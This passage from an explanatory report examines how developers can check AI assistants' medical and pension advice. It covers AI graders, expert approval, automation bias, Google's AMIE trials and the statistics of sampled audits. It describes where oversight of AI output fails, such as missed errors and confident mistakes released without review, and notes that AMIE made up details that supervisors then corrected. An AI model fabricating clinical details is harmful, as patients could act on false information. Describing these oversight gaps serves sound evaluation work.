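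Graders also miss problems that they don't look for or lack the information to spot. In one of the South African cases, the jury's models focused on a correct final diagnosis and overlooked the danger of the incorrect diagnoses listed as possibilities at admission. In another, the specialists considered a stroke diagnosis risky partly because the patient was young, but the models had not been given the patient's age. A grader reading a pension conversation has the same problem if the chatbot never asked the client's age.

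Adding more graders doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On eight diagnoses, at least one model in the jury made a severe miss, and on five of those, at least two models did. The jury's average was no safer than its best member, o3, which had a severe-miss rate of 3.2% compared with the jury's 4.2%. In MedQADE, the best combination of five graders had almost exactly the same kappa as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

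A grader can also overlook the same things as the assistant, such as water tablets. Choosing a grader from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

Experts make mistakes too, so when an AI grader disagrees with an expert, the expert may be the one who is wrong. One South African panel gave a diagnosis a low safety score for omitting tuberculosis, even though the diagnosis listed it.

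### What graders do better

An AI grader's main advantage is that it can check every answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates that each AI label costs $0.06. At that price, grading a million answers would cost $60,000 a day, compared with $7.5 million if a doctor spent three minutes on each one. Today's price depends on the model and the length of the rubric, but the gap is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.

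That makes a grader valuable as a filter, even if its kappa is low. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 ibuprofen answers are harmful, and a grader flags 95 of them along with 5% of the safe ones. Its kappa is only 0.26, because most of its flags are false alarms. But pharmacists would find those 95 by reading just the 590 flagged answers, at a cost of $8,850 instead of $150,000 for all 10,000. A developer choosing a filter should therefore look at missed harms and false alarms separately, and not rely on kappa alone.

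The South African study provides some evidence for this use. The jury compared AI diagnoses with those of the hospital's doctors, and the researchers sent specialists many of the cases where the two conflicted most. The specialists disagreed with the hospital's diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases they reviewed, and were more likely to disagree when the jury's safety score was lower.

Graders can also be very consistent. When Rouillard and colleagues had each model score three diagnoses 30 times, o3's safety scores varied by about a tenth of a point. The other models' scores varied more, as did some of the scores for qualities other than safety. The jury ranked the AI systems in much the same order as the specialists, so a grader that is too strict can still show which version of an assistant is better.

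AI graders may be particularly useful where they can check a text against its source. *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries* reports that a grader of clinical summaries agreed with physicians about as well as physician reviewers did, and reduced the time and cost of review. Such a grader can find most of the information it needs in the patient's record, but not in a short question about ibuprofen.

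### What a developer can delegate

In medicine, developers can reasonably let an AI grader decide whether an answer meets an expert's written criterion or matches an expert's reference answer. They can also use a grader to compare versions of an assistant and to choose which answers a doctor should read first. They should test the grader on their own questions before relying on it, and again whenever the grader or the assistant changes.

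Experts still need to decide what belongs in the rubric and how serious each mistake would be. They also need to read some of the answers the grader passes, since a fault missing from the rubric may never show up in the scores. If a mistake could put someone in hospital, a grader's approval is not enough to declare an individual answer safe.

In finance, PRBench supports delegating the same kind of rubric check to an AI model, though mostly for questions from professionals. The model could check whether a pension chatbot asked about age, debts and other income, or whether it promised a guaranteed return. A qualified adviser should still decide whether moving to cash suits a particular client.

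## What happens when an expert must approve answers before users see them?

Pre-release review is the most obvious safeguard against answers that could put someone in hospital or cost them their savings, because an expert sees every answer before a user can act on it. People often judge cheaper methods by how close they come to this level of protection. To make that comparison, a developer needs to know how many errors reviewers stop and which answers can safely skip review.

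### Who requires approval

In medicine, expert approval is required largely because of the rules on who may practise. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, explain that a licensed professional has to remain accountable for a patient's diagnosis and treatment plan. They also describe how some existing services arrange this. At K Health, an online clinic, a chatbot interviews the patient, a clinician reviews the transcript, and every prescription needs a physician's review. On the health platform Alan, a general practitioner has to rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The first phases of Utah's AI prescribing pilots also rely on doctors' approval.

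The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, but not every chatbot that answers health or pension questions is in that class. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14 requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't generally require an expert to approve each answer. The duties for high-risk systems have been delayed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

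Awareness is a modest requirement, since a doctor can know all about automation bias and still approve a wrong answer.

### Choosing which answers to review

Having experts review every answer is too expensive for a widely used assistant, so a developer will want them to review only the answers most likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide how many answers to review. Most of these researchers work at Scale AI, which sells expert-made data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in how much expert work companies think they need.

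Their method, called READY, looks for the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target:

*Minimise C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y*

Here *π* is the policy, the rule that decides which cases go to an expert. *C* is the average cost per case, *R* is the share of cases that end with the right result, and *Y* is the target.

In the version they tested, the AI system finishes a case and states how confident it is. If its confidence reaches a threshold *τ*, its answer stands. If not, an expert reviews the case. In slightly simplified notation, this gives:

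*R(τ) = c × a + (1 − c) × h*

*C(τ) = m + k × (1 − c)*

The share of cases released without review is *c*, and the share of those that are right is *a*. The share of reviewed cases that are right after review is *h*. Running the AI costs *m* per case, and each review costs *k*. Raising the threshold sends more cases to experts, which costs more but should leave fewer mistakes among the unreviewed answers. The developer wants the lowest threshold that still meets the target.

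A threshold chosen to suit one set of cases will usually do worse on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose each threshold on half of their cases and tested it unchanged on the other half. A policy passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its reliability was above the target. When choosing the threshold, they aimed five percentage points above the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed with this margin and only 46% without it.

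### What a 76% target required

The researchers applied the method to 16 AI systems that audited 750 cases from patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and give one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, experts had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better. The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 cases, calculated from the published results.

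| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases an expert reviews | 392 | 296 |
| Wrong verdicts that nobody reviews | about 133 | about 114 |
| Wrong verdicts that remain after review (assumed) | about 39 | about 30 |
| Final accuracy | 82.8% | 85.6% |

Both systems ended well above 76%, partly because of the safety margin and partly because round-number confidence scores allow only a few possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five different confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to an expert. GLM-5.2 needed review in only 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2% on the new cases, but it failed because the lower end of its estimate was 72.5%.

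These steps also make comparisons at a single target unreliable. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its mistakes better, but 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 therefore illustrates why accuracy alone can't determine how much review a system needs, but the exact size of the gap means little.

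No expert reviewed any cases for this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of the cases they received, then tried other values.

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | GPT-5.4: cases needing review | Claude Sonnet 5: cases needing review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |

The assumption matters more than the choice of system, at least for GPT-5.4. The researchers also used the same figure no matter how many cases they sent for review, although they acknowledge that reviewers may do worse when they receive only the hardest cases.

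An accuracy target of 76% allows almost one wrong verdict in four. That might be tolerable for a first pass through old records, if someone checks the results before acting on them, but not for telling patients which painkillers they can take. At a target of 85%, every system needed experts to review more than 90% of cases, which left almost no savings. No policy could exceed 90% accuracy, because the experts themselves were assumed to be right 90% of the time.

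The method would suit advice to users if a developer had much better systems and had measured its reviewers' performance. The developer would also need a good way to tell which answers are wrong, because a confidence threshold releases an assistant's confident mistakes. In the audits, more than three-quarters of the remaining errors for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were in cases that no expert would have seen. Chatrath and colleagues didn't test financial advice, where it would be harder to establish the right result for each case.

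### How many errors reviewers miss

Selective review can fail twice, because the system may not send a harmful answer to an expert, and the expert may approve it anyway:

*Share of harmful answers stopped = share sent to an expert × share of those the expert catches*

If a system escalates 80% of harmful answers to experts and the experts catch 75% of those, review stops 60% of all harmful answers. If the system sent every answer to experts, they would see all the harmful ones but still miss some.

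The clearest measurement of the second problem comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
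|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these scans wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how doctors respond to a supposed AI, not how often a real one errs. A real system would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Reviewers would then have fewer errors to catch, but they might also trust the system more and check less carefully.

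Doctors can also follow wrong advice from a chatbot, even after training in how to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult chatbot advice, which contained errors for one group but not the other. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o and the dates as May to July 2025. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those exposed to errors scored 14 percentage points lower and were 18.3 points less accurate in naming the most likely diagnosis. These figures need checking against the trial itself, because the newsletter wrongly says it compared doctors with AI to doctors without it.

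Wrong AI advice can make a doctor less accurate than no advice would. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI recommendations helped a great deal, but incorrect ones reduced accuracy significantly below its starting level.

*Black Box Warning* summarises a study of heart tracings in which reviewers did better. When a machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

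Suppose that 300 of 10,000 ibuprofen answers are harmful and a pharmacist reads them all. If the pharmacist catches three-quarters of the harmful answers, 75 still reach users, compared with about 225 if the pharmacist catches only about a quarter, as the moderately experienced radiologists did. Neither rate comes from pharmacists checking chatbot answers, so a developer can't assume that either applies.

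### Why the results differ

Some of the studies that find automation bias may exaggerate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who had little reason to think hard about questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A pharmacist who is liable for a reply may check it more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment.

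Evidence from real clinics gives this some support. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot used before patients saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the comparison covered all the notes together, so it can't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

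Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Both the model and the doctors' experience with such tools are now out of date, but the result shows that experts may not use a good answer even when they have access to one. Chatrath and colleagues also cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

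Comparable trials with financial advisers are hard to find. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more when an AI's output is harder to check. An adviser who approves a pension recommendation after a three-minute check therefore seems at high risk of deferring to the AI. This is only an inference from medical research. A trial that gave advisers deliberately unsuitable recommendations would provide better evidence.

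### Editing notes and messages

Human review cut clinically significant errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-generated draft, which would cost about $11 at $150 an hour.

Clinicians editing these notes have a large advantage over a pharmacist checking an ibuprofen answer, because they were usually present at the appointment, while the pharmacist knows only what the user typed. Even so, the review warns that omissions from the notes may be particularly hard to identify.

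AI-drafted replies to patients' messages are closer to chatbot advice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and the measured time savings were inconsistent.

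In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a patient wrote about knee and elbow pain, and the system drafted a 103-word reply that mentioned a possible X-ray, physical therapy and test results that weren't yet available. The physician sent a 59-word reply instead.

Doctors edit the drafts frequently, which suggests that they do read them. Researchers commonly measured how much of the text changed and how long the messages were, but neither measure shows how many wrong drafts reached patients, because a doctor can shorten a reply, make it friendlier and still miss a dangerous omission.

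### Google's test of physician approval

Google has tested approval more directly with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that interviews patients by text. In Vedadi and colleagues' experiment, AMIE could ask questions but was instructed not to give a diagnosis or other personal medical advice. A second AI agent checked each message for such advice and rewrote the message if necessary. After the interview, AMIE wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A supervising doctor could edit both, then approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

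Because the doctor didn't have to be present during the interview, they could review the case whenever convenient. Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. The supervising doctors didn't know whether a note came from AMIE or a person.

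The supervising experts approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. An automated grader found that AMIE listed the right diagnosis first in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the doctors. According to the paper, the human groups were unfamiliar with the set-up and had no training in it, so the results probably underestimate what clinicians can do.

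The supervisors' edits added little. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They rated the supervisor's decision favourably in only half of the scenarios, and usually criticised the supervisor for not editing the notes appropriately. The supervisors did consistently correct details that AMIE had made up.

There are some innocent explanations. The supervisors couldn't question the patient, and they may have edited the notes for purposes the independent physicians didn't have in mind, such as billing. They also found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long. But we can't assume from this experiment that a doctor's changes always make an answer safer. When the AI's draft is better than most of the edited versions, approval may do more to make someone accountable for the advice than to improve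 it.

The researchers didn't plant errors in the notes, so the 93.3% approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous messages a supervisor would catch. The rate could be high because the drafts were good, because the supervisors were too trusting, or both.

### Watching real patients live

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed each patient up to five days before an urgent-care appointment and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

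One of seven physicians watched each patient's conversation with AMIE live through a shared screen, but did not approve AMIE's messages before the patient saw them. The physician had to interrupt if there was a risk of harm, the AI caused significant distress, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the same physician spoke to the patient and could correct any errors straight away.

A hundred patients completed the conversation and 98 of them attended their appointment. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they commented on three. In one they checked that the patient didn't have an emergency condition, in another they clarified when to seek emergency care, and in the third they corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports instead that physicians corrected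 or added to as many as six conversations.

AMIE's suggestions were reasonably accurate. Three doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks after the appointment. It was somewhere on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and at the top in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe as those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners, but less practical and less cost-effective. (Patients never saw these plans.)

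The results are encouraging for a closely supervised system, but the study had no comparison group and Google's parent company paid for it. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental-health complaints and known pregnancies. An assistant open to the public would get questions about all of these. None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

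Live supervision takes more of a physician's time than reading a finished draft, because the physician has to watch the whole conversation while the patient types. Such close supervision makes sense for a first trial with real patients, but it could take the physician longer than answering the question directly.

In the same study, the patient's own doctor was supposed to see AMIE's transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to look at it. A developer that relies on approval therefore needs software that holds back the answer until someone has opened and approved it. Even then, the developer can't be sure how carefully that person read it.

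### Helping reviewers catch more

One remedy is to make experts think about the question before they see the AI's answer. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites research proposing this as a way to reduce over-reliance. For the ibuprofen question, the pharmacist could first list what a safe reply must ask or mention, then compare the draft against the list. Someone who has just written "water tablets" is more likely to notice if the draft leaves them out. This takes longer than reading the draft alone. A short list is probably the best compromise, because a pharmacist who writes a complete answer first saves no time.

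Adding an explanation to the AI's answer is less promising. The same paper cites a finding that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. It also reports that training doesn't reliably eliminate automation bias.

Another approach is to tell reviewers when to be suspicious. Sheikh, Alizai and their colleagues designed a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the physicians see how accurate the model usually is and a colour-coded signal of confidence in each case. A warning colour could direct a pharmacist's attention to a doubtful answer, but a reassuring colour on a wrong answer might make the pharmacist less careful.

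A developer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting answers with known errors among the real ones and making sure that no planted answer can reach a user. If pharmacists catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 60% and 79%. The developer could then use that measurement to estimate how accurate reviewed answers will be, instead of assuming a figure like READY's 90%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including answers that are correct in every sentence but fail to ask an essential question, because a pharmacist who catches every wrong dose may still miss those.

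A second reviewer can also help, at roughly twice the cost, but as with a second model grader, the benefit depends on the two making different mistakes. Two pharmacists reading the same fluent draft are likely to overlook some of the same things. To make their mistakes less similar, the developer could first give the second pharmacist only the user's question, then show the draft after that pharmacist has written down what a safe answer needs.

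## How much can an audit of a random sample prove?

A sampled audit takes far less expert time than pre-release review, but it checks answers only after users have received them. Its value depends on how much a random sample can prove about the answers no expert reviewed.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a pharmacist reads 100 randomly chosen answers about ibuprofen and finds none harmful. Some of the unread answers may still be harmful. If a share *p* of all answers is harmful, each randomly chosen answer has a 1 − *p* chance of being safe, so the chance that all *n* answers in a sample are safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In a sample of 100, all the answers would be safe 37% of the time if 1% of all answers were harmful, but only 0.6% of the time if 5% were.

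The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have just a 5% chance of occurring:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

This is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Drug-safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three. They use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

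The table shows the bound for several sample sizes, with the cost at $15 per judgement.

| Clean cases | Harmful rate could still be as high as | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | $1,500 |
| 250 | 1.2% | $3,750 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $15,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | $44,925 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | $449,340 |

A limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many clean cases. A developer may also want more than 95% confidence when a mistake can put someone in hospital. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula for samples with no events that works at any confidence level. At 99%, the shortcut for the upper limit on the error rate becomes 4.6 ÷ *n*, and ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 clean cases.

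A sample of 100 answers with no harmful ones is compatible with 3% of all answers being harmful, but also with one in a million, so the bound is not an estimate of the true rate.

A good assistant can easily fail such an audit. If 1 in 2,000 of its answers is harmful, that is half a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet a sample of 2,995 will contain no harmful answers only 22% of the time. If the pharmacist finds one harmful answer, the developer needs about 4,740 cases in total, with no further failures, to show that the rate is below the limit. The developer should decide on the sample size and the number of failures it will allow before the audit starts. It can't keep drawing new samples until one passes, because an assistant exactly at the limit would pass at least one of ten such audits 40% of the time.

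### When the sample contains some failures

If the pharmacist agrees with 95 of 100 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. For an assistant that gives a million answers a day, that means the pharmacist would dispute roughly 20,000 to 110,000 of them. Agreement on 380 of 400 answers would narrow the range to about 92% to 97%. Halving the range takes about four times as many answers.

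### Why the number matters more than the percentage

How much an audit of 10% of conversations can prove depends on the number of conversations read. A clinic with 500 conversations a month would read 50, and even if all 50 were safe, more than 5% of the month's conversations could be harmful. A company with a million conversations would read 100,000, at a cost of $1.5 million. If all of those were safe, it could rule out a rate of harmful conversations above 0.003%.

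The margin of error for a random sample of *n* cases from a total of *N* is approximately:

*Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))*

Only the last part depends on the total number of answers, and it stays close to 1 unless the sample is a large share of them. If 1% of answers are harmful and experts read 1,000, the margin is 0.59 percentage points when there are 10,000 answers (a 10% sample) and 0.62 when there are a million (a 0.1% sample).

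The percentage of conversations audited does matter for catching individual cases. An audit of 10% has a 90% chance of missing any particular harmful conversation. If five conversations in a month were harmful, it would miss all five 59% of the time. The chance of including at least one would reach 95% only if 29 were harmful. A developer can therefore use a small audit to measure the error rate, but not to find the people who received bad advice.

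A large sample can also contain very few of the people most at risk. Suppose 3,000 clean conversations include only 30 with people who have advanced kidney disease. The bound is 0.1% for all users but 9.5% for that group.

The formulas also assume that the developer chose each case separately. If the developer picks 100 savers and reads ten of each saver's conversations, it has fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, because an assistant that misunderstands a saver's debts in one conversation may do so in all ten.

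### When the auditor makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the auditor recognises every harmful answer. If pharmacists miss 40% of harmful answers, a true rate of 1% will look like 0.6%. A clean sample of 100 is then consistent with a true rate of up to 4.9% instead of 3.0%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,992 clean cases instead of 2,995. The developer can measure how often its auditors miss errors by planting known ones, as it would for reviewers who approve answers.

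Auditors also sometimes mark a safe answer as harmful. Two numbers describe both kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the auditor marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of safe answers that the auditor passes. The rate the auditor reports is:

*Reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

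*True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for model graders and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose the auditors' sensitivity is 60%, their specificity is 99%, and 1% of answers are harmful. The auditors will flag 0.6% of answers correctly and 0.99% wrongly, or 1.59% in total. The formula turns this back into 1% only if the developer knows the specificity very accurately, because when harm is rare, a small error in the specificity can change the result a lot. If the developer believed the specificity was 99.5%, the corrected rate would be 1.8%, and if it believed 98.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.15%.

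The simplest remedy is to have another expert check every answer the auditor marks as harmful. In this example, the second expert would check only about 16 of every 1,000 answers. If this check removes nearly all the false alarms, the developer only has to correct for the harmful answers that the auditor misses.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly judged 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, for a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers used these two rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledged that this assumes both rates stay constant across the whole set.

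A developer may not know its auditors' exact sensitivity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on a judge's error rates into the estimate. A simple version is to report a range. If auditors catch between 50% and 80% of harmful answers and raise no false alarms, a reported rate of 0.6% means a true rate between 0.75% and 1.2%.

The same arithmetic can set a pass mark before an audit begins. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate reported by an imperfect judge. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which is about confirming that a parasitic disease is gone from an area, calculates how many positive tests a survey can tolerate. Suppose auditors with 60% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity read 3,000 answers, and the developer wants to show that fewer than 1% are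 harmful. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the auditors would mark about 21 answers as harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the developer can accept no more than 13 answers marked as harmful.

An adviser often can't judge pension advice if the chatbot never asked about the client's circumstances. Suppose an adviser reads 1,000 transcripts, finds the advice suitable in 800 and can't judge the other 200. Leaving those 200 out would give a sample of 800 with no failures and an upper bound of 0.4% on the failure rate, but as many as 20% of the 1,000 clients may have received unsuitable advice. The developer should report the unjudged cases separately, and contact some of those clients for the missing facts if it can.

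### Reading more of the risky cases

A developer can learn more from the same number of readings by sampling risky conversations more heavily. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The developer divides the conversations into groups, takes a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of all conversations:

*Overall rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all cases × harmful rate in its sample)*

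Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations about painkillers. In 5% of them, the user mentions kidney disease or several medicines, and the assistant gives a harmful answer in 4% of these. It gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of the rest, so the overall rate is 0.295%. The table compares two ways of choosing 1,000 conversations for pharmacists to read.

| | Simple random sample | Stratified sample |
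|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations read | about 50 | 250 |
| Other conversations read | about 950 | 750 |
| Harmful answers the pharmacists should find | about 3 | about 11 |
| Margin of error (percentage points) | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The stratified sample is as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,850, and it gives the developer more harmful answers to learn from.

The weights are essential. Suppose the pharmacists find ten harmful answers among the 250 risky conversations and one among the other 750. The correct estimate is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.13%, or about 0.33%. Without the weights, eleven harmful answers in 1,000 would suggest a rate of 1.1%, almost four times the true rate.

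The developer must still sample the group it believes to be safe, which contains about a third of the harmful answers in this example. Each conversation the pharmacists read from that group represents about 127 others, so a single harmful answer there changes the estimate a lot. A model grader can sort the conversations. Its mistakes reduce the benefit of sorting but won't bias the estimate, as long as the experts sample every group and apply the right weights.

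For pension advice, a developer might use the same formula and oversample clients close to retirement or with large debts.

### Combining a few expert labels with many model grades

A cheap grader can score every conversation while experts label only a sample. The developer could then correct the grader's reported rate using its sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, examined when this gives a more precise estimate than the expert labels alone. They estimated the sensitivity and specificity of seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was good enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the human labels alone, but GPT-4.1 Mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

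When errors are rare, a grader must be very accurate to help. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, if an assistant is right 99% of the time and the grader recognises right and wrong answers equally well, the grader must classify just over 99% of each correctly before it helps.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the two sources differently. The expert labels show how far the grader is off on average, and the developer subtracts that error from the grader's result on all the other cases:

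*Estimate = average grade on the N unlabelled cases − average of (grade − expert label) on the n labelled cases*

A grade or label is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one. The variance of the estimate, which determines its margin of error, is:

*Variance = Var(grade − label) ÷ n + Var(grade) ÷ N*

The first part is small when the grader and the expert usually give the same verdict. The second part is usually tiny because the grader can score so many cases. A biased grader is acceptable because the subtraction removes the bias, provided that the developer chooses the labelled cases at random and has not trained the grader on them. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation and call it the "difference estimator".

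A poor grader can make this estimate less precise than the expert labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every grade by a weight *λ*. The estimate remains unbiased whatever fixed weight the developer chooses. With the best weight, the variance is:

*Variance = (Var(label) ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² ÷ (1 + n ÷ N))*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the grades and the expert labels. If the grades are uninformative, *ρ* is zero and the variance is the same as with the expert labels alone.

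Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are incomplete, for instance because they don't ask which blood-pressure tablets the user takes. A grader flags 70% of the incomplete answers and 5% of the complete ones. Pharmacists label 1,000 answers, and the grader scores those and 100,000 others. The best weight for the grader's scores is then about 0.57.

Suppose the pharmacists find that 10.8% of the answers in their sample are incomplete. The grader flags 12.2% of the same sample but 11.5% of the other 100,000 answers, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of incomplete answers than the rest. The adjusted estimate is 10.8% + 0.57 × (11.5% − 12.2%), or 10.4%.

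The table compares the precision of the methods for this grader.

| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 1.9 | 1,000 |
| Grades corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 2.4 | about 590 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 1.7 | about 1,190 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 1.5 | about 1,590 |

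With the best weight, the developer gets about 1.6 times as much from each expert label, the equivalent of 590 extra labels that would have cost about $8,800. At the $0.06 per AI label estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, having the AI grade all 101,000 answers would cost about $6,100, so the developer would save little unless it was going to grade them anyway. Having it grade only 10,000 answers plus the 1,000 that experts labelled would cost $660 and still be worth about 510 extra expert labels.

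The benefit almost disappears when bad answers are rare. If only 1% of answers were incomplete, most of the same grader's flags would be false alarms, and each expert label would provide only about as much information as 1.09 labels without the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of complete answers instead of 5%, that figure would rise to about 1.7. To measure rare harms, a developer therefore needs a grader that rarely flags safe answers.

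The method also needs enough expert labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 because the methods it tested became unstable with fewer. It studied statistical relationships in text data, not simple error rates, so 200 is only a rough guide. The formulas for the margin are also unreliable if the experts find few or no failures, in which case the developer should use the bound for a clean sample.

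Most research on these methods assumes that the developer fixes its sampling plan in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Newer versions let the developer choose which conversations to label as results come in. This could direct experts to the most informative conversations, but the calculation has to account for how the developer chose those conversations.

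### The twofold limit

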